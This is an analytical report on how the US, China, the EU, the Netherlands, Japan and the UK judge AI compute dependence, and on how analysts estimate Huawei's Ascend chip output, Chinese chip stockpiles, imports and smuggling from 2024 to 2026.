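The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, published in March 2026, is the Chinese government's fullest statement of its plans for compute by 2030. In the English translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, the *Outline* promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. The government wants high-performance AI chips, and software and hardware that China controls. It also plans to study the feasibility of "ultra-large-scale" AI computing clusters.

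The chapter on computing power contains no target for chips or total capacity. The planners did publish numbers for other infrastructure, including 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G and at least 420 gigawatts of power transmission from west to east. They may have left out a compute target because it could show foreign governments how far China had to go, or because it could embarrass officials if factories missed it, but both explanations are guesses.

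Much of the chapter is about getting more out of existing hardware. The government plans to monitor computing capacity nationwide and direct work to wherever it is available. It also wants more organisations to rent compute instead of building their own data centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, sees this as a response to American export controls. She argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research but can do a lot to reduce waste, since many small data centres compete for the same scarce chips. If better scheduling raised the average load on a chip from 30% to 60%, the chip would do twice as much work, but a foreign analyst who counted only chips would miss the improvement.

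The planners also propose to explore building computing infrastructure abroad. They wrote this eight months before the United States extended its licensing rules to chips that Chinese companies rent overseas.

AGI has a small place in the plan. The planners call for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in a passage that also covers AI agents and robotics. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translates the Chinese term as artificial general intelligence, while the writer Johanna Costigan says it means "general-purpose" AI and refers to the range of uses, without the American emphasis on human-like intelligence. Costigan also notes that the government's work report for 2026 doesn't mention general AI, which suggests it is a long-term goal. A separate list of research projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

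Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI mainly as a tool for manufacturing, health care and other sectors. The plan broadly supports his account, though it leaves the government free to change its emphasis. Beijing's expectations for AI affect how it judges its own dependence. A government that expected AGI by 2028 would give up a lot by turning away H200s, while one that expected decades of gradual adoption could accept slower progress now to build its own chip industry.

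### The European Union's risk assessments

The European Union began a joint assessment of advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies in October 2023. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, listed these four among ten critical technology areas in its *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) and asked member states to assess the four with it by the end of that year. The Commission chose technologies by how far they could transform other sectors, whether armed forces could use them as well as civilians, and whether governments could use them to violate human rights.

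EU strategy divides economic risks into four categories. For AI hardware they might look like this:

- **Supply chains:** an earthquake in Taiwan stops deliveries of AI chips to European data centres.
- **Critical infrastructure:** hackers shut down one of those data centres.
- **Technology leakage:** an engineer takes designs for a lithography machine to a foreign competitor.
- **Coercion:** a foreign government threatens to withhold chips unless the EU drops a law.

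The Commission's 2023 recommendation deals only with technology leakage. That focus suits Europe as the home of ASML, but Europe's largest weakness in AI hardware is probably a supply chain and coercion risk, its reliance on chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. The two kinds of risk overlap in practice, because the Commission asked assessors to identify present and future chokepoints and to map the EU's position in each technology.

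Assessors were to identify the main threats, consider geopolitics and take evidence from companies. They were also to rank each vulnerability by its potential impact and the likelihood of that impact. The Commission set no scale for either measure and did not explain how to combine them, so two careful assessors could rank the same risks differently. For example, a 5% chance of losing €10 billion and a 50% chance of losing €1 billion both have an expected cost of €500 million, but many ministers would worry more about the first because the possible loss is much larger.

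The Commission also decided that the assessments would not be country-specific. This made it easier for 27 governments with different relations with Beijing and Washington to take part. But the rule makes likelihood harder to judge, because the chance that someone steals a design depends a great deal on who wants it. Assessors could instead describe types of actor, such as a state intelligence service or a commercial competitor.

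The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023) splits AI hardware between two of the four assessments. It places processors and the most advanced chipmaking equipment under semiconductors, and high-performance computing and cloud services under AI. Estimating how much compute Europe could count on in a crisis would require both assessments.

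The European Commission planned to classify the results of its semiconductor and AI assessments, and no public version of either appears to exist. In January 2025 it asked member states to review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies since the start of 2021, to see whether money and know-how were reaching countries that might misuse them. In December 2025 it set out how the EU should combine its trade, investment and research tools to reduce strategic dependencies.

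The EU aims for 20% of the world chip market by value by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. The forecast covers every kind of chip, including those in cars and washing machines, so it is almost useless for judging Europe's access to AI chips.

### The Netherlands, Japan and the United Kingdom

The Netherlands is home to the lithography company ASML, so its officials focus mainly on exports. In March 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, told parliament in a letter that the government would require export licences for more chipmaking equipment, including the more advanced DUV lithography machines. Her stated aims were to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons and other unwanted military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. The letter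 named neither China nor ASML. A year later, the Dutch military intelligence service openly reported that Chinese spies had targeted the Dutch semiconductor industry to strengthen China's armed forces.

Schreinemacher looked for machines that could make a decisive difference to advanced chip production and then judged each export separately. This method requires detailed knowledge of the machines but no estimate of how many AI chips a buyer might produce with them. A minister deciding whether to license ten machines would presumably want such an estimate, but if the government had one, it did not publish it.

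Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 sets a legal test for dependence. The government can designate a product as critical if people or the economy cannot do without it, Japan relies too heavily on foreign supply, actions abroad could interrupt that supply, and existing measures are not enough. In December 2022 the government designated semiconductors, cloud computing software and nine other products, which allowed it to subsidise computing capacity as a matter of national security. In April 2024 the economy ministry approved up to 72.5 billion yen for five companies to build AI supercomputers in Japan.

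The subsidies were meant to reduce Japan's reliance on American cloud companies. But Sakura Internet, which was due to receive most of the money, was filling its data centres with Nvidia chips. Japan would gain control over who used the machines and under which laws, but would still depend on the United States for new ones. The ministry's main target for chips is 15 trillion yen in annual domestic sales by 2030, about three times the 2020 level. Like the European target, it doesn't measure how much AI hardware Japan would have.

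Britain's published work is mostly about its own shortage of compute. An independent review for the government found in March 2023 that the UK had 1.3% of the capacity on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ranking leaves out most commercial AI data centres, and Chinese operators had largely stopped submitting their best machines, so the true share may have been quite different. In July 2025 the government set a target of 420 "AI exaflops", or 420 billion billion operations per second, for its public research computers by 2030.

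Converting that figure into chips takes some care. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the target works out as:

- 420 exaflops ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 212,000 H100-equivalents

That answer is probably about twice too high. Isambard-AI, the largest of these machines when the target appeared, has 5,448 Nvidia chips with the same processor as the H100, and its rating is about 21 exaflops. Nvidia reaches such ratings by assuming that a chip can skip half of the calculations, which many AI programs do not allow. The target is 20 times Isambard-AI's rating:

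- 5,448 × 20 ≈ 109,000 H100-equivalents

Someone who compared the British target with a count of Chinese chips without checking how each side rated its hardware could be wrong by a factor of two, even if the chip count was correct.

### How the assessments compare

The table compares the main public documents of each government. The American row refers to the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment.

| Government | Whose hardware is the worry | Quantities | Time horizon | AGI |
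| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | China's growing independence; supplies from Taiwan | None for chips | Mainly one year | Not mentioned |
| China | American chips and foreign chipmaking tools | None for compute in the plan; Ren's 70% | 2028 for Ren; 2030 for the plan | A brief reference to "general AI" |
| European Union | European technology that might leak, to no named country | None in the 2023 recommendation | No fixed date | Not mentioned |
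| Netherlands | Dutch machines in foreign factories | None | Long term, no date | Not mentioned |
| Japan | Foreign chips and cloud services | Sales and subsidies in yen | 2030 for chip sales | Not in the 2022 act |
| United Kingdom | Its own lack of compute | Exaflops | 2030 | In separate scenarios on advanced AI |

None of these documents estimates how many AI chips a rival has. Japan and Britain published figures for what they plan to build or sell, which are easier to produce than a count of a rival's chips because their ministries can look them up or decide them. The documents also give no figure for how much Chinese chip production would fall if the Dutch government, at American request, stopped ASML from servicing machines in China.

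## How is a rival's production of AI chips estimated?

Most public estimates of China's AI chip production come from research firms, think tanks and Huawei's competitors. These analysts usually start with the parts. Every AI chip needs logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, as well as stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and time on a packaging line. The scarcest of the three limits how many chips a company can finish.

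### The production formula

To estimate a year's output, analysts take the smallest of three ceilings and multiply it by the packaging yield, the share of chips that still work after assembly. The ceilings are:

- working logic dies ÷ dies per chip
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- the number of chips the packaging lines can assemble

The number of working dies is the number of wafers, times the dies on each wafer, times the logic yield.

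This example uses illustrative quantities for a chip like Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Suppose a foundry sets aside 120,000 wafers a year, each wafer holds 78 dies, and 40% of the dies work. The designer has 5 million memory stacks and can package 1 million chips a year, with a packaging yield of 80%.

- Logic: 120,000 × 78 × 40% ÷ 2 ≈ 1.87 million chips
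- Memory: 5 million ÷ 8 = 625,000 chips
- Packaging: 1 million chips
- Output: 625,000 × 80% = 500,000 chips

Halving the logic yield to 20% would lower the logic ceiling to about 936,000 chips, but output would stay at 500,000 because memory would still be the limit. Output would fall only if the yield dropped below about 13%, whereas 10% more memory would add 50,000 chips. An intelligence agency would therefore not improve its estimate of current output by finding out this foundry's exact yield, though the yield would matter again if the memory shortage ended.

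Analysts must also account for the time it takes to turn a blank wafer into packaged chips. JP Morgan estimates that this takes around eight months for an Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chips finished in 2026 would therefore come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. If SMIC started 10,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 20,000 a month in 2026, an estimate of 2026 chip output should use 160,000 wafers, not the 240,000 started that year.

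### Where the inputs come from

Analysts often estimate wafer capacity from sales of chipmaking equipment. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Huawei's spending on such equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024. That made Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer, two years after it had bought almost none.

Counting only one type of machine can overstate production. Industry sources told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough DUV lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month. But it was making only about 20,000 a month at 7 nanometres, because it lacked American tools for etching, coating and inspection. It later got those tools from other Chinese plants, including those of two companies that had told American suppliers they would make only older kinds of chips. An analyst relying on the sales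 records would have assigned the tools to the wrong factory.

Some records also give the wrong country. Kessler (2026) mentioned a $252 million settlement with the American toolmaker Applied Materials over illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment in his testimony to a House committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*.

Satellite images can show that a company is building a new factory or research site. CSIS quotes an investor in Shenzhen who says that anyone can see Huawei's new lithography research site there on Google Earth. But such images don't show which machines are inside or how well they work, so analysts mainly use the images to judge what a company might produce some years later.

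Published estimates of Chinese capacity differ considerably. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, while CSIS's sources said it was aiming for 50,000. A Wall Street Journal report retold by udn put China's advanced output in 2025 at about 30,000 a month. Part of the difference may be timing, since an expanding factory makes more wafers in December than in an average month that year.

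The number of dies on a wafer is easier to work out, because specialists can open a chip, measure the die and calculate how many would fit. The die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C measures about 666 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer.

Yield is harder to estimate because outsiders must rely on people who work in the industry. Sources told CSIS in early 2025 that about 20% of SMIC's Ascend dies worked fully. The Financial Times reported 40% around the same time. CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked at reduced performance, in which case both figures could be right. CSIS's sources also put the packaging yield of the 910C at about 75%.

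The dispute matters a lot if one looks only at logic. If SMIC made 50,000 wafers a month and used them all for the 910C, CSIS's figures would give:

- 50,000 × 80 × 20% ÷ 2 × 75% = 300,000 chips a month, or 3.6 million a year

With a 40% yield, the estimate would be 7.2 million a year. Huawei has made far fewer than either number because it hasn't had enough memory and SMIC also uses its advanced lines for phone processors and other customers. How SMIC divides its wafers is a business and political decision, which can't be inferred from a count of its machines. The House Select Committee on China (2025), in a letter to the commerce secretary, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei first.

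Teardowns also show who made the parts. In October 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that the 910C contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. This is strong evidence about the chips TechInsights opened, but a few samples can't show what share of several hundred thousand chips had the same parts. Specialists use teardowns to judge manufacturing processes as well. SemiAnalysis examined a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, to see how SMIC was making denser chips without EUV machines, and concluded that each further step would add cost and risk.

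In September 2025, Huawei announced four Ascend chips for the next three years and said it had developed its own high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Analysts can estimate each chip's performance from the specifications Huawei published, but the company gave much less information about how many chips it would make.

### Stockpiles of dies and memory

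Huawei's output in 2025 depended heavily on foreign parts it had stockpiled. Shell companies ordered Ascend dies from TSMC and passed them to Huawei, in violation of American export controls. Government officials told CSIS there were more than 2 million of these dies, and Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. At two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 75%, that is enough for between 750,000 and 1.1 million 910Cs. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated about 1 million.

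Huawei had time to stockpile memory too. News of the American plan to restrict HBM leaked in August 2024, but BIS did not announce the rule until 2 December and did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that last month. They put China's total foreign supply at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks.

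A stockpile of parts can make a country's chip industry look stronger than it is. Suppose a country makes enough parts for 250,000 chips a year and has stored enough for another million. It could produce 750,000 chips a year for two years before falling back to 250,000. An analyst who counted only finished chips would miss the coming drop. Estimating current output only from the parts the country makes each year would give a figure two-thirds too low.

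Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year and that the TSMC dies would last at most nine more months. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out during 2026. Neither group can rule out new supplies. A July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) warned that a gap in the foundry rules might still be letting an unknown number of advanced chips reach China.

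### The Commerce Department's estimate for 2025

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. This remains the most specific public estimate by an American official. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned lawmakers against a false sense of security and said China was "catching up quickly". His department does not appear to have published the calculation behind the number.

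Officials and journalists were not always clear about which chips the number covered. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) reports that Kessler's boss, Howard Lutnick, had said the week before that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those used for AI training or in smartphones. The total can't have included phone chips, because Huawei sells millions of phones with processors from SMIC. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* describes Kessler's figure as a limit on China's production of Huawei's Ascend chips alone.

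Private estimates were higher. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites people familiar with Huawei's plans. Nvidia gave the US government its own forecast, which The Wire China obtained. The closest thing to a final count came from IDC in 2026, and its data appear in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

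| Source | Chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Ascend chips Huawei could make |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | Planned production |
| Nvidia, cited by The Wire China | 1 million | Huawei's expected sales |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend chips with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
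| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced |
| IDC, cited by The Decoder | About 812,000 | Huawei's shipments in China |

IDC's count is about four times the most that Kessler said Huawei could make. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis came within 1% of IDC's count, but the two firms may talk to some of the same people in the industry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent counts would be. Nvidia's forecast was nearly a quarter higher than IDC's count. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make Huawei look strong, since it wanted permission to sell more chips in China, but its forecast was still much closer than the government's.

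McGuire's summary makes the private estimates look closer to the official one than they were. He reports that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 because of the memory shortage. In the SemiAnalysis article, Patel and colleagues give 805,000 for 2025. Their range of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026 and assumes that Huawei would have only Chinese memory.

Kessler told lawmakers how many chips Huawei could make. The plainest meaning of that includes chips built from a stockpile, and by that standard his ceiling of 200,000 was far too low. His number might still be defensible if he meant something narrower. If he was counting only chips with dies from SMIC, it's hard to say whether he was right. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had memory for, but McGuire thinks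 SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910-series chips. If Kessler meant chips made entirely from Chinese parts, 200,000 was probably too high, because China was only beginning to make HBM.

By December American officials had sharply raised their estimate, concluding that Huawei would be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the House committee's letter. Huawei was reportedly preparing to make 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. The officials' judgment affected export policy. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cited a person familiar with the discussions, who said President Trump allowed H200 sales after concluding that the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered comparable AI systems.

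The officials may have considered only the limit set by the supply of logic dies. Patel and colleagues had calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every die, but only about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. Epoch AI now expects about 430,000, so the officials' estimate of "a few million" looks at least four times too high. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked the Commerce Department for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026. Kessler's prepared testimony in July 2026 contained no new estimate of Huawei's output.

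### Estimates for 2026

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in all, twice as many as in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal report that udn retells. Epoch AI also arrives at 1.5 million, by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 950PRs with a slower type of memory instead of HBM
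- 430,000 910Cs with HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in before 2026
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Because Epoch AI took the first number from press reports of Huawei's plan, only the other half of its total is a new estimate, which makes the match with the newspaper's total less striking.

Patel and colleagues forecast that without more foreign memory Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026. They estimated that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000. But Huawei changed its chip design, and the 950PR probably uses memory similar to that in phones and laptops, which China can make in quantity. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

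This memory moves data at half the speed of the 910C's, so Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for prefill, the stage at which a model reads a user's request. Prefill needs a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. They may be right, but using it allowed Huawei to make far more chips than the supply of HBM would suggest. Analysts should therefore treat the number of HBM stacks per chip as something a designer can change.

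Huawei also made the logic dies smaller, about 400 square millimetres each. If flaws fall at random and 20% of the old dies worked, about 38% of the smaller ones would. A wafer holds around 143 of the smaller dies, compared with 80 of the old ones. Together, these changes would raise the number of good dies per wafer from 16 to about 54. The real improvement may be quite different, because SMIC makes the new dies with a newer process that could have more flaws or fewer.

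Revenue offers a rough check on these totals. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025 and expected about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Dividing these figures by 812,000 chips for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026 gives averages of about $9,200 and $8,000 per chip. The drop is a little odd, since the price of the 950PR had reportedly risen by 20%. The revenue forecast may have left out later orders, Huawei may be keeping some chips for its own data centres, or the 1.5 million total may be too high.

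Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's report, compare the two companies by computing power. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about one-seventh of the performance. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 are:

- Huawei: 1.5 million chips ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents
- Nvidia: 5.9 million chips ≈ 23 million H100-equivalents

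Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The estimates are uncertain, but even at the extremes of their ranges, Huawei produces no more than 6% as much as Nvidia. The difference in practice is probably larger because Nvidia also has better software.

### Why published figures differ

Confusing dies with chips can double an estimate. The House committee's letter says that TSMC made nearly 3 million "chips" for a Huawei shell company, but these were dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so they would make fewer than 1.5 million 910Cs even if every die survived packaging.

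Growth in the number of chips can also differ from growth in computing power. The 950 has about half the performance of an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 provide about 540,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining 340,000 or so in the estimate's total come from 430,000 910Cs, or about 0.8 each, which makes Huawei's older chip the more powerful one by this measure. If a 910B, which has one die, counts as 0.4, the mix of chips that Patel and colleagues reported for 2025 equals about 580,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips would then rise by 86% from 2025 to 2026, but computing power would rise by only about 50%.

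The words "make", "ship" and "sell" also refer to different quantities. Kessler gave a limit on what Huawei could make, Epoch AI estimates what it made, IDC counts shipments, and Nvidia forecast sales. A chip that comes off the packaging line in December may reach its buyer in February, so these totals can differ for a given year even when all of them are correct. The gap between capacity and output is usually larger, as the official forecast of "a few million" 910Cs shows.

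Estimates for Huawei are also easy to confuse with estimates for China. IDC counted 1.65 million AI cards from all Chinese suppliers in 2025, about half of them from Huawei, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.12 million for all Chinese suppliers in 2026, up 136%. That implies only about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of IDC's total. DIGITIMES counts "high-end" chips for cloud data centres, which is presumably a narrower category. Comparing IDC's 2025 figure with DIGITIMES's 2026 figure would therefore make Chinese output appear to grow by only 29%.

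The broadest figures cover all the computing power in a country, whoever made the chips. The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, according to udn. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, because China also has other domestic suppliers and uses many foreign chips.

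### Is China catching up?

The case that China is catching up is based largely on growth and on Chinese companies' plans. Huawei's chip output nearly doubled in a year. China's chipmakers want to raise advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, according to udn. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones. He considers production capacity the only serious problem and expects it to ease considerably after five years.

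Huawei also says it has found a way to make denser chips without the newest machines, by stacking layers of logic in a method called LogicFolding. He Tingbo, the head of its chip business, said in May 2026 that Huawei would use the method to start making 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). TSMC plans to mass-produce such chips in 2028, so the gap between them would shrink from about five years to three. Huawei's claim is a company's promise about a product five years away, and Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding until 2030.

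The argument that the gap is widening rests on how fast Nvidia is growing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, cited public estimates that, adjusted for performance, American firms would make at least 20 times as many AI chips as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026. McGuire compared the companies' published plans and found that Nvidia's best chip would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

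McGuire also tested his argument with a scenario that he considered very generous to Huawei, in which it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Its computing output would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%. He described the 2025 figure as double the highest public estimates, but IDC later reported almost exactly that number. His central estimate of 400,000 was about half of what IDC reported, but his conclusion still held because he had also tested it against the higher figure.

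The figures for 2026 also suggest that the gap in total compute is growing. By the estimate above, Huawei's computing output rose by about 50%. Nvidia's chip count rose by 31%, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million, so its average chip needed to improve by only about 15% to match Huawei's growth. Nvidia is moving to much faster chips, so the actual improvement was almost certainly larger.

China is doing better at replacing foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's computing output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. This gap would shrink less than the memory gap because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips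 would limit its output almost as much as the memory shortage.

Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China greatly expands its memory production and devotes 30% of it to HBM. Huawei would then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But even 12 million would be about 14 times Huawei's 2026 output. That growth matters more than the ratio with Nvidia for judging whether the United States could still slow Chinese AI by withholding chips.

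## How are imported, smuggled and rented chips counted?

China's own chipmakers supply only part of the computing power that Chinese companies use. To estimate the total, analysts start with the chips in the country at the beginning of a year, add domestic production, legal imports and smuggled chips, and subtract retired chips. They add rented compute last, since a renter has it only while the contract runs.

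With made-up figures in H100-equivalents, the account might look like this:

- Chips in the country in January: 2 million
- Domestic production: + 600,000
- Legal imports: + 100,000
- Smuggled chips: + 400,000
- Retired chips: − 200,000
- Chips in the country in December: 2.9 million
- Rented abroad: + 1 million
- Total available: 3.9 million

This country would lose a quarter of its compute if foreign data centres ended their contracts. In early November 2026, for example, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology.

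The categories can also overlap. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents a chip to a Chinese company and later ships it to China illegally. The chip moves from the rented category to the smuggled one, and an analyst who takes the two figures from separate studies may count it twice.

### Legal imports

Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China in 2024, five times the number of Ascend 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made that year, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Their total computing power depends on the mix of models. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the weakened H20. Because an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, a million H20s would add only about 170,000 H100-equivalents. A million H800s, an earlier export model with the H100's processing speed but slower links between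 chips, would add about a million.

In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, and it has since approved limited quantities. Sales of the H200 started slowly after the licensing change of January 2026. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026) reports that American officials in July called the number shipped to China "trivial". A month later, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described successful shipments as highly uncertain. However, China made official exceptions to its own restrictions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

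Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter, before the company stopped shipping. Nvidia assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China in its fourth-quarter outlook, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026).

These sales seem too low to account for the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have booked some of the revenue, resellers may have supplied part of the stock, or the report may be wrong. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* mentions only a "large number" of chips there. Because Beijing has in effect blocked H200 imports, an analyst should probably count almost none for 2026, though the stock could cross the border quickly if Beijing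 allowed it.

### The CNAS estimate of smuggling

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Estimates of chip smuggling draw on four kinds of evidence. Two of them suggest that smuggling is likely but don't measure its scale. One is the precedent of Russia, where shipments of American chips from China rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022 despite sanctions, according to customs data. The other is motive. Of 22 notable AI models that developers in China had built on their own by 2025, and whose hardware was known, only two had trained on Chinese chips.

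Press investigations and online listings give some quantities. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including an order for servers with 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, another order worth $103 million, and a Singapore case involving $390 million of servers. At the first order's price of about $50,000 per chip, the three cases would account for about 12,000 chips. That is less than a tenth of the central estimate of 140,000, so most of the estimate comes from extrapolation.

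The listings are weaker evidence. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. They estimated a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 from the stock that sellers claimed to have, but they call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers may advertise the same chips, and a seller may claim stock that he hopes to obtain later. The estimate also measures unsold stock in December rather than the number of chips that arrived during the year.

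To combine the evidence, Grunewald and Fist ran a Monte Carlo simulation of two channels, small purchases through resellers and large purchases through cloud companies. They set a range of plausible values for each uncertain input, such as the size of an order. The simulation drew a value from each range, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. They used the middle result as their central estimate.

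A simpler version with invented inputs shows why the range is so wide. Suppose an analyst believes that there are about 30 smuggling operations, with a 90% range of 15 to 60, and that each moves about 2,000 chips a year, with a 90% range of 500 to 8,000. The central estimate is 30 × 2,000 = 60,000 chips a year. If the two errors are independent and symmetric on a ratio scale, the 90% range for the total is about 13,000 to 280,000. Learning that there were exactly 30 operations would narrow the range only to 15,000 to 240,000, because the number of chips each one moves is more uncertain.

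CNAS asks readers to treat the result as a distribution of possible outcomes, since the model extrapolates from known cases. Elsewhere in the paper, Grunewald and Fist make a stronger claim, that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips. This is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000 and has a middle estimate of 140,000, because a good part of the distribution must lie below 100,000.

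Their estimate is also 11 times higher than their earlier one. In October 2023 they gave a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The increase follows press reports of orders for hundreds or thousands of chips, where earlier reports had described tens, so the estimate depends heavily on what journalists happen to find.

CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. For inference, or running a finished model for users, the range is 1% to 30% and the median is 6%. The inference share is probably lower because the H20, which China could still buy legally that year, moves data from memory faster than the H100, though it calculates much more slowly.

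Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in total by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, near the bottom of that range.

Epoch AI says the documented amount equals roughly a quarter of what China obtained from legal imports and domestic production. Those sources must therefore have supplied about 1.2 million, and the share of smuggled chips in the total would be:

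- Low estimate: 290,000 ÷ 1.49 million ≈ 19%
- Median: 660,000 ÷ 1.86 million ≈ 35%
- High estimate: 1.6 million ÷ 2.8 million ≈ 57%

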